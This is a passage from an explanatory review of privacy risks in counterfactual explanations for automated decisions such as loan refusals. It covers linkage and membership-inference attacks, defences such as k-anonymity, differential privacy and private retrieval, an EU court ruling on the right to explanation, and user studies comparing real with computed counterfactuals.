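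Recombined counterfactuals are harder to link to a real person. If NICE copies only Fiona's salary into Lisa's row, the age and city are still Lisa's and do not identify Fiona. But NICE sometimes has to copy every differing value, which reproduces the neighbour's record. Goethals adds that if a method changes a real record only slightly, a clever attacker can still guess the private values with high confidence.

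### Hiding one person in a group

As a defence, Goethals and her co-authors make each counterfactual k-anonymous, which means that its quasi-identifiers fit at least k people in the training data. Their algorithm, CF-K, replaces exact quasi-identifiers with ranges or lists and leaves the private attributes as they are:

1. Start from a real counterfactual. If its quasi-identifiers already fit k people, go to step 3.
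2. Pick one of the 20 closest records with the desired prediction at random, and widen the quasi-identifiers to include it. Repeat until at least k people fit.
3. Try small changes to the ranges, and keep those that improve the result while k people still fit.
4. Start again from step 1 a set number of times, and keep the best result.

Fiona's closest accepted neighbour is Gina. Widening the age range to 24–27 includes both of them and Ingrid. The lender now tells Lisa that she would have received the loan if she were three to six years older, lived in Antwerp and earned $60,000. Lisa can no longer tell which of the three women earns that amount.

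However, the model may not accept everyone in the range. Goethals measures this with pureness:

pureness = combinations of values that get the desired prediction ÷ all combinations of values in the counterfactual

In the example, the model accepts a single woman in Antwerp earning $60,000 at 24 and 25 but refuses her at 26 and 27. The pureness, or share of combinations the model accepts, is 50%, so Lisa could do what the explanation described and still be refused. With more features there can be too many combinations to check, so the experiments estimate pureness from a random sample of 100.

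Wider ranges are also less informative. Goethals measures this loss for a numerical feature by dividing the width of the range by the feature's full range in the data. Ages in the example run from 23 to 70, so a range three years wide has a loss of 3/47, or 6.4%. The loss for gender and city is zero, so the average over the three quasi-identifiers is 2.1%.

The experiments used random forests on six datasets, with NICE set to return complete real records and k set to 10. Goethals compared CF-K with Mondrian, a standard algorithm that anonymises a whole dataset before anyone takes counterfactuals from it.

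| Dataset | People with unique quasi-identifiers | Information loss: CF-K | Information loss: Mondrian | Pureness: CF-K | Pureness: Mondrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US census income | 3% | 0.6% | 16.0% | 99.8% | 90.3% |
| Contraceptive choice | 4% | 3.8% | 7.1% | 93.2% | 69.2% |
| German credit | 84% | 21.4% | 59.6% | 98.5% | 90.5% |
| Heart disease | 5% | 2.8% | 53.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Hospital costs | 6% | 3.4% | 26.0% | 91.4% | 63.8% |
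| Informs (income) | 76% | 10.0% | 36.3% | 85.3% | 72.4% |

CF-K lost less information than Mondrian on every dataset, and its pureness was at least as high. This makes sense, because CF-K has to hide only the people whose records appear in explanations. But the comparison may exaggerate the difference. Goethals describes Mondrian as anonymising the test set, which was smaller than the training set that CF-K used, and a smaller set needs wider ranges to hide the same number of people.

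Pureness depends partly on which features count as quasi-identifiers. In the heart data, these were only age and sex, which had little influence on the model, so widening them into ranges could hardly change a prediction. On the Informs data, roughly one in seven combinations within the ranges did not lead to the desired prediction. Average pureness also doesn't show how many individual explanations were fully valid. Goethals suggests that when pureness is 100%, a range may even help the applicant, since "a teacher or a nurse" offers more options than "a teacher".

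CF-K's counterfactuals stayed closer to real records than NICE's recombined ones. On German credit data, the average distance to the nearest training record was 1.22 for CF-K with k set to 10 and 2.48 for NICE(plaus). But CF-K took between 4 and 32 seconds on average, depending on the dataset, while NICE can retrieve a real neighbour in milliseconds.

In five of the six datasets, the protection removed more information from explanations based on members of the smaller demographic group, because fewer people share their quasi-identifiers. Pureness did not differ between the groups.

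*Feature-based Learning for Diverse and Privacy-Preserving Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) reports a second test of the idea, with worse results. The code for CF-K could not be obtained, so the test made the output of several other methods, including DiCE, 2-anonymous. In most cases this protected sensitive attributes better, but it greatly reduced validity even though k was only 2. One type of linkage attack still often succeeded against DiCE. CF-K kept validity higher, perhaps because it takes pureness into account when it chooses ranges.

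Even a correctly anonymised counterfactual can reveal someone's identity. Goethals notes that an attacker may have background knowledge or combine several explanations. If Lisa knows that Ingrid was refused, she can rule Ingrid out as the person behind the counterfactual. If another applicant receives an explanation with the same private attributes but an age range of 21–24, the two ranges overlap only at 24, which is Fiona's age.

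### Finding out who was in the training data

In the linkage attack, Lisa knows that Fiona is in the data and learns her salary. In a membership inference attack, the attacker already has a person's details and wants to know whether that person was in the training data. The answer can be sensitive in itself, for example if a hospital trained its model only on patients with a particular disease.

Babaei and colleagues tested whether an attacker could find this out from a collection of counterfactuals without any access to the model. They combined six attacks designed by other researchers for synthetic datasets, which look for signs that the released rows are unusually close to a person's record. One attack compares the share of counterfactuals that resemble the record with the share of the population that does. Suppose 2% of the counterfactuals resemble a certain person but only 0.5% of the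 population does. The ratio of 4 suggests that the method drew on that person's record. If both figures were 2%, the resemblance would suggest only that the person is typical.

The researchers trained each model on 60% of a dataset and generated counterfactuals for people in a separate 20%. They used the combined attack to score equal numbers of members and non-members of the training data. The attacker had 500 other records from the same population for comparison.

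The first step was to count how many training records each counterfactual matched exactly. DiCE's KD-tree option returns complete real records, while the last two methods in the table compute their values by gradient search.

| Method | Compas (reoffending) | Adult (census income) | ACS income (newer census data) | HELOC (credit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, KD-tree | 3.45 | 1.22 | 1.01 | 0.81 |
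| NICE | 3.02 | 0.76 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| DiCE, gradient | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wachter's search | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The averages can exceed 1 because several people may have identical records. Compas has only eight features, so a row that NICE assembles from two people's records often matches a third person's. HELOC has 23 features, and NICE's rows there almost never match anyone's record. The KD-tree's 0.81 is odd, since a training record should match at least itself. Rounding may have slightly altered some values.

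The next table gives the attack's AUC, the probability that it scores a random member higher than a random non-member. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Method | Compas | Adult | ACS income | HELOC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE, KD-tree | 0.624 | 0.509 | 0.510 | 0.534 |
| NICE | 0.615 | 0.514 | 0.511 | 0.515 |
| DiCE, gradient | 0.602 | 0.512 | 0.505 | 0.491 |
| Wachter's search | **0.694** | 0.513 | 0.513 | 0.495 |

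On the two census datasets, the attack did barely better than guessing for every method. Babaei and colleagues conclude that the most realistic counterfactuals leak the most. The HELOC results give this some support, since only the two methods that use real values have an AUC above 0.5. The Compas results do not fit, because the highest AUC belongs to Wachter's search, whose counterfactuals never matched a training record.

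This may be because the researchers removed from the non-members everyone whose record exactly matched a training record. Duplicates are common in Compas, so this leaves only non-members with unusual records, while the members still include many typical people. An attack could then tell the groups apart by how typical their records are. The researchers seem to have filtered the comparison records in the same way, so those records would not correct for this.

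Wachter's search would make such a shortcut easy. On Compas, it moved the queries by only 0.014 on average, compared with 0.388 for the KD-tree, so its counterfactuals were nearly copies of ordinary people's records from outside the training data. These show what a typical record looks like but not who was in the training set. Comparing members with equally typical non-members would show how much of the 0.694 reflects real leakage.

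Still, a synthetic counterfactual is not automatically private. NICE's mixed rows matched three real people on average on Compas, and even values that match nobody depend on a model that learned from real people. An older attack uses that dependence. Models tend to be more confident about records they trained on, so those records often lie further from the decision boundary and have more distant counterfactuals. The attack, which needs access to the model, reached an AUC of 0.652 against DiCE's gradient method on Compas, though the filter may have inflated that figure too.

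For complete real records, the AUC probably understates the danger because it averages over all members, many of whom may never appear in an explanation. If the attacker knows that the lender shows real records, an exact match shows that someone with those details was in the data. A stricter measure is the share of members the attack finds while wrongly flagging only 1% of non-members. By this measure, real records leaked most on HELOC and Adult. On HELOC, the attack found 4.7% of members with the KD-tree, 1.9% with NICE and 0.9% with either gradient method. On Adult, it found 3.1% with the KD-tree, 1.7% with NICE and at most 1.1% with the gradient methods.

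Babaei and colleagues warn that a weak attack does not prove the data are safe. Besides differential privacy, they suggest giving everyone in a class the same few typical examples, so an attacker has fewer counterfactuals to collect.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect what an algorithm releases. An algorithm M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one person and any set of possible outputs S:

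P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger protection. At ε = 1, adding or removing a person can make an output at most about 2.7 times as likely, apart from the small allowance δ (delta). At ε = 10 the factor is about 22,000, which is a very weak guarantee.

This definition almost rules out showing real records. Suppose Fiona's exact row can appear in an explanation only if she is in the data. The probability that it appears is zero without her, so it can be at most δ with her, and researchers often set δ to around 1 in 100,000. A lender that wants this guarantee for its explanations therefore has to generate counterfactuals instead of retrieving them.

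The lender can also train the model with differential privacy, as Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) did in *Explanations Leak*. Their method limits how far each record can shift the model's weights and adds random noise. They combined this with active learning, which chooses the most informative training records so that the model needs fewer people's data. They tested values of ε from 1 to 10 on brainwave recordings and on Wi-Fi signals that show which building a person is in.

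The attacker in these tests trains imitation models on data they control, so they know which records are members, and learns how the models' outputs differ between members and non-members. Ezzeddine and colleagues found that releasing counterfactuals made such attacks more effective. They conclude that privacy, accuracy and explanation quality have to be balanced.

The guarantee covers the trained model but not the counterfactuals, which came from NICE, a method that copies values from real records after training. Noise in the model's weights does not disguise a copied value such as a salary. *SoK* (2026), a review of privacy attacks that use explanations, warns against overstating defences whose guarantees do not match what needs protecting.

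### Retrieving a record without revealing the query

Applicants may also want to keep their data from a lender until they have a good chance of approval, especially if they can apply only a limited number of times. *Private Counterfactual Retrieval* (2024) introduced a way for them to find the accepted record nearest to their own without disclosing theirs. *What If, But Privately* (Meel, Nomeir and colleagues, 2025) developed it further.

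The basic method uses two servers that hold the same accepted records and do not communicate with each other about queries. In a small example with one feature, years in the job, every calculation keeps only the remainder after division by 101.

1. The applicant has been in the job for 3 years and picks a secret random number, say 40. They send 3 + 40 = 43 to the first server and 3 + 2 × 40 = 83 to the second. Every number from 0 to 100 was equally likely, so neither server learns anything from its own message.
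2. Take an accepted record with 7 years. Each server squares the difference between 7 and the number it received. The first then adds a random number that the servers share, say 10, and the second adds twice that number. Their answers are 94 and 39.
3. The applicant subtracts the part that comes from their own secret number, which is 85 for the first server and 37 for the second. This leaves 9 and 2. Twice the first minus the second is 16, which is the squared distance between 3 and 7.
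4. The applicant does the same for every accepted record and finds the smallest distance. A further protocol then delivers that record without revealing which one they chose.

The servers must not pool their messages, 43 and 83, because doubling the first and subtracting the second gives 3, the applicant's real value. A lender that saw both messages would learn everything the method is supposed to hide.

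The applicant also learns their distance to every accepted record, which is more than they need. Meel and colleagues offer two ways to reveal less. Diff-PCR reveals only the differences between distances. Mask-PCR adds random amounts that are too small to change which record is nearest. In one of their examples, the squared distances are 325 and 365, and each gets a random addition of up to 39. The first can rise to 364 at most, so it stays smaller than the second. Both versions provably leak less about the database than the basic method.

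Applicants may also want to keep some features fixed. In *Private Counterfactual Retrieval With Immutable Features* (2024), Meel and colleagues describe two ways to do this without the lender learning which features are fixed. Both need three servers. If no accepted record matches on those features, the applicant learns that the database has no suitable counterfactual.

None of these methods protects the person whose record the applicant receives, so Lisa could still recognise Fiona. Hiding the query may even make a linkage attack harder to stop, because the lender cannot tell whether someone has entered their own data or made-up values close to those of a person they know.

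### What the EU's highest court decided

In 2017, Wachter and colleagues read the GDPR as giving people no legally binding right to an explanation of automated decisions. In 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that the regulation does give them "a genuine right to an explanation".

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked how the assessment worked, and Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy meant it didn't have to tell her more than it already had. According to the Austrian court, the information she had received suggested that her credit was very good, although her actual profile rated her not creditworthy.

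The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. For profiling like this, the judges said, the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell the customer how far a variation in her personal data "would have led to a different result". This closely resembles a counterfactual explanation, but the judges presented it as acceptable, not required, and did not discuss how a company should choose the variation.

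The customer wanted to check whether the explanation was true, so an expert for the Austrian court had proposed giving her a list of other people's scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The judges ruled that a company must give such information to the supervisory authority or the court if it believes the information contains trade secrets or protected data about third parties. The authority or court then weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the customer may see. National law cannot automatically exclude access whenever it would compromise a trade secret.

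The judges also repeated that companies should, wherever possible, communicate personal data in ways that do not infringe other people's rights. This gives lenders a reason to avoid showing another customer's complete record when a variation of the applicant's own data would explain the decision. Rewording a real record as a list of changes can still reveal it, since Lisa reconstructed Fiona's record from such a list.

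## Experiments with the people who read the explanations

Showing someone a real record puts another person's privacy at risk, so a lender has reason to ask whether real records help readers more than computed ones. Scores for distance and plausibility don't measure how much an explanation helps, and few researchers have tested this with readers. The 2021 review that Warren and colleagues cite for the small number of case-based methods also counted user tests. Of 117 papers on counterfactual explanations, 36 reported a study with people. Only 25 tested a particular method, and only seven compared one method with another.

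The review lists five gaps in how researchers evaluate counterfactuals. Researchers rarely test counterfactuals with users, define plausibility by intuition, disagree about how many features may change, seldom report coverage, and compare too few methods. Among methods with a specified limit on changes, the limit ranges from one or two features to as many as 30. The reviewers knew of no user study showing which distance formula matches people's sense of closeness.

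Existing experiments measure different outcomes, such as whether readers like an explanation, trust the system more, get better at predicting its decisions, or make better choices. An explanation can improve one of these outcomes without improving the others.

### A game with closest and real counterfactuals

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) compared computed counterfactuals with complete rows from the training data. Participants played Alien Zoo, an online game about feeding a pack of aliens. They started with ten aliens and did not know which plants were healthy. In each of 12 rounds, they chose up to six leaves of each of five plants, and a model calculated how much the pack grew or shrank. After every second round, they saw their last two choices next to counterfactuals showing what would have worked better.

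One group saw the closest counterfactual, in the sense of Wachter's search. The other group saw only counterfactuals that were rows in the training data. The model was a small decision tree that had learned from data with a hidden rule. The pack's growth depended on plant 2, but only if the meal also contained one or two leaves of plant 4, or at least four of plant 5. Plants 1 and 3 had no effect. An invented meal shows how the two kinds of feedback could differ:

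| Leaves of | Player's choice | Closest counterfactual | Row from the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant 1 | 1 | 1 | **2** |
| Plant 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Plant 3 | 0 | 0 | **1** |
| Plant 4 | 0 | **1** | **1** |
| Plant 5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The closest counterfactual shows the player that one leaf of plant 4 was missing. The training row would also have made the pack grow, but the player can't tell from it that the extra leaves of plants 1 and 3 made no difference.

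Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and randomly assigned 50 to each group. They excluded 26 for reasons such as rushing, failing attention checks or giving the same answer throughout the survey. That left 40 people in the closest group and 34 in the training-row group.

The researchers expected the training rows to work better because repeatedly seeing typical items should help people build an accurate picture of the data. Instead, the closest group ended with larger packs. The gap appeared late and was significant only in rounds 11 and 12, while the overall difference between the groups was not significant (p = 0.11). The p-value of 0.012 for round 11 does not seem to account for testing twelve rounds separately, so the evidence comes mainly from round 12, where the averages differed by about 1.1 standard deviations.

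Pack size also exaggerates differences in skill at choosing meals, because growth compounds each round. A pack of ten that grows by 20% a round reaches 89 after 12 rounds, while one that grows by 10% reaches 31.

In a survey after the game, the players with larger packs did not show a better understanding of the rule. When asked which of the five plants were relevant, the closest group judged 2.85 correctly on average and the training-row group 3.21. Guessing would give 2.5. The difference between the groups was not significant, but only the training-row group did significantly better than guessing. Both groups took about the same time to decide, and they rated the feedback as almost equally helpful (3.70 and 3.64).

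Kuhl and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Small changes may have seemed more plausible to players because they resembled what the players had just done. A near miss may also have motivated them to improve, and larger differences may have taken more effort to process. The experiment can't separate these reasons.

### From alien food to a loan refusal

The experiment is a good test of how the usual drawback of real records, their greater distance from the query, affects readers. It is a poor test of their usual advantage, which is that they show which values occur together, such as ages, incomes and job tenures in lending data. The game's data contained every combination of plants equally often before the researchers drew the training sample by chance, so the training rows were no more typical than the rows left out.

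The players also had no prior knowledge that could make one meal look more realistic than another. Loan applicants know a lot about jobs and savings, so they may dismiss a counterfactual that describes an impossible career. Kuhl and colleagues limit their conclusions to novices exploring an unfamiliar system.

Acting on the advice was also much easier in the game than it is for a refused applicant. A player could change any plant immediately without affecting the others, and try again a few seconds later. An applicant may get only one explanation and need years to act on it, and raising their income will usually change their savings too.

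The difficulty of learning from a case with many differences is the part most likely to carry over. In the loan example, a refused applicant who sees the nearest accepted applicant's record has the same problem as the player who saw the training row.

### Whether readers can recognise a real case

In *Capturing Users’ Reality*, Förster, Hühn and colleagues (2021) showed the same people both real and synthetic cases from a familiar domain. They wanted "coherent" counterfactuals, meaning ones that readers find realistic and suitable as an explanation. Their method searches for a row that has the desired prediction, is close to the query, and lies where the estimated data density is high. It searches using random changes instead of gradients.

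The data described 44,957 houses for sale in Germany, and a neural network sorted them into eight price ranges. In one example, a house in need of renovation fell into the €200,000 to €350,000 range. Its counterfactual, in the €600,000 to €800,000 range, was well kept and had floor heating, seven more square metres of living space and two more parking spaces.

In an online survey, 46 students each rated ten houses near their place of study, on scales from 0 to 3. Some houses were real, and some were counterfactuals from the new method or from a version of Wachter's search adapted to categories. The rest were random mixtures, made by drawing each value separately from the training data.

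| Source of the house | Realism | Typicality |
|---|---|---|
| Real listing | 1.70 | 1.44 |
| Density-guided method | 1.78 | 1.32 |
| Adapted Wachter search | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Random mixture of real values | 1.06 | 0.82 |

Students rated the density-guided houses about as realistic as the real ones, and neither difference between those two groups was significant. They rated the adapted Wachter houses significantly lower than the density-guided ones. Even the real houses averaged little more than half the maximum score for realism. The data may be partly responsible, since most listings had missing values and the recorded construction years go back to 1058.

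The random mixtures scored lowest even though all their values were real. This supports the earlier doubt about calling a row plausible just because its values come from real records. However, random mixing is a much harsher test than most recombined counterfactuals face, because methods such as NICE usually keep most of the query's values together.

The students then compared houses with their counterfactuals. Because the researchers used only generated counterfactuals for this part, the study does not show whether a real or a generated house would explain a price better. It does show that people can find a generated house as realistic as a real one.

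### Real cases as evidence

Readers may react differently to a case when they know it is real. Nugent and Cunningham (2005), in *A Case-Based Explanation System for Black-Box Systems*, argue that past cases are convincing because they are "real evidence". A user may doubt a computer-generated rule but will usually accept that a past case happened. They cite a 2003 trial on predictions of blood-alcohol levels, in which explanations using past cases scored significantly better than those using rules.

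That trial compared cases with rules, so it can't show how much of the advantage came from the cases being real. An invented drinker with a weight, a meal and a number of drinks would also be more concrete than a rule. To separate the effect of being real from the effect of being concrete, researchers would have to show people the same case and tell only some of them that it was real. Förster and colleagues could not test this, because their students judged for themselves how real each house seemed.

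Early case-based explanations also had a different purpose from counterfactuals. They typically supported the system's prediction by showing a similar case with the same outcome. Nugent and Cunningham describe work suggesting that the most similar case is not always the most convincing. A case between the query and the decision boundary can be more convincing. For example, a lender could justify refusing the applicant who scored 9 by pointing to another who scored 15 and was also refused. Cunningham and Nugent (2009), in *Gaining insight through Case-Based Explanation*, likewise conclude that systems should select cases for their usefulness as explanations instead of just showing the nearest neighbour.

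Convincing people is also a doubtful goal if the system may be wrong. The refused applicant might accept the decision more readily after seeing a real person who was refused with a better score, even if the model treated both unfairly.

### Predicting the system and liking the explanation

Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, measured understanding and opinion in the same experiment. Their 127 participants used a simulated app that predicted whether a person was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app based its predictions on five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the stomach was full or empty.

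In a training phase, participants predicted the app's decision for 40 people and saw the correct answer after each one. The counterfactual group also read what would have changed the decision, for example that three units instead of four would have kept John under the limit. The causal group read that John was over the limit because he drank four units, and the control group read only that he was over the limit. All groups then predicted another 40 decisions without feedback or explanations. Finally, they rated their satisfaction and trust on several items, and the researchers added up the ratings.

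| Group | People | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 41 | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal | 43 | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control | 43 | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group, but the advantage was about four more correct answers out of 80. It did not predict significantly better than the causal group. It rated its satisfaction and trust significantly higher than the causal group did, but not significantly higher than the control group did.

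The prediction test does not support the conclusions a researcher would draw from asking only about satisfaction, which are that counterfactuals are much better than causal explanations and that causal explanations may be worse than none. Byrne, in *How people understand counterfactual explanations for decisions by AI systems*, also reports that people's preferences for counterfactuals do not fully match how accurately they predict an AI system's decisions.

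The researchers computed every counterfactual by changing one feature of a case in fixed steps until the decision flipped. The experiment shows that a synthetic counterfactual can help people predict a system's decisions, but not whether a real one would help more.

### Categories and quantities

In the same experiment, participants improved between the training and testing phases on questions about gender and stomach fullness, which are categories, but not on questions about units, weight or duration, which are quantities. The doctoral thesis *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024) reports two further experiments, with 136 and 211 people, and also concludes that people understand explanations about categories more easily.

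Warren and colleagues took this as a reason to prefer counterfactuals that change categories, and so developed a method for turning numerical changes into labels such as "high" and "low". But the improvement on categories did not depend on which explanation people had read, and it could have come just from practice with the app. It is therefore good evidence that people learn categories more easily, but weaker evidence that changing a category makes a counterfactual more helpful.

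The number of possible values may matter more than the type of feature. Gender and stomach fullness had two values each in the experiment, while weight had 36 and duration 60. Participants' accuracy in the testing phase tended to fall as the number of values rose. If the number of values is the reason, a category with many values, such as the 418 counties in the German housing data, could be as hard to learn as a quantity.

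A counterfactual that is easy to learn from can also be useless as advice. Warren and colleagues give the example of a woman who is over the limit after drinking five units in an hour on an empty stomach. In their "good" counterfactual, the drinker weighs ten kilograms more and drinks for half an hour longer. In their "better" one, the drinker is a man with a full stomach. She may learn more about how the app works from the second, but she can't act on the change of gender. Of the four changes, only drinking more slowly and eating first are useful to her, and each counterfactual includes just one of them.

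### How many changes readers want

The usual argument for sparsity is that readers learn more from fewer differences. The Alien Zoo result fits this, but Kuhl and colleagues did not vary the number of changes separately from the distance. Warren and colleagues changed a single feature in every counterfactual, so they didn't test whether two or three changes would work less well.

People asked about their preferences usually favor counterfactuals that change more than one feature. Accounts of the evidence differ on how many. Warren and colleagues mention three or four differences in *Features of Explainability*, but two or three in their later paper on case-based counterfactuals. Either range casts doubt on treating a single change as ideal, and the higher one exceeds Keane and Smyth's limit of two.

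The second part of the housing survey also hints that readers will accept more changes if the result makes sense. Förster and colleagues asked the students whether each pair of houses differed in exactly the features that explained the price difference, and whether the houses differed in too many features. The density-guided counterfactuals changed a median of six features, compared with three for the adapted Wachter search. Students found the density-guided counterfactuals less sparse in 63% of the comparisons, but also found them more suitable as explanations in 63%. Neither result was significant at the usual 5% level.

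The students also could not know which features the neural network had used. They could judge whether a renovated house with better heating should cost more, but not whether the heating had affected the network's prediction. Extra changes that match people's ideas about house prices could make an explanation seem more suitable while making it less informative about the model.

The thesis reports that people generally preferred simple explanations in two experiments, with 213 and 313 participants. The preference depended on how probable the explanations were, how the researchers presented the domain, and whether people were explaining causes or effects. A fixed limit on the number of changes doesn't account for these differences. It may still be a sensible default, but these experiments don't show that understanding drops sharply after the second change.

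### Acting on the advice

An explanation can help people understand a decision, or change what they do next, without improving their choices. In the salary experiments described at the start, counterfactuals made people more willing to recommend changes to Tom, even though the AI system had learned only correlations. Byrne also reports that counterfactual explanations can influence whether people choose safe or risky options.

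Warren and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which participants used a simulated app that gave advice on insulin doses for people with diabetes. Some participants saw rules as explanations, others saw examples, and a control group saw no explanation. Neither type of explanation made people better at predicting the app's advice, although those who saw rules believed they understood it better. People also tended to follow the advice when it was wrong. If real cases are as persuasive as Nugent and Cunningham argue, telling patients that an example comes from a real person could make them even more likely to follow wrong advice.
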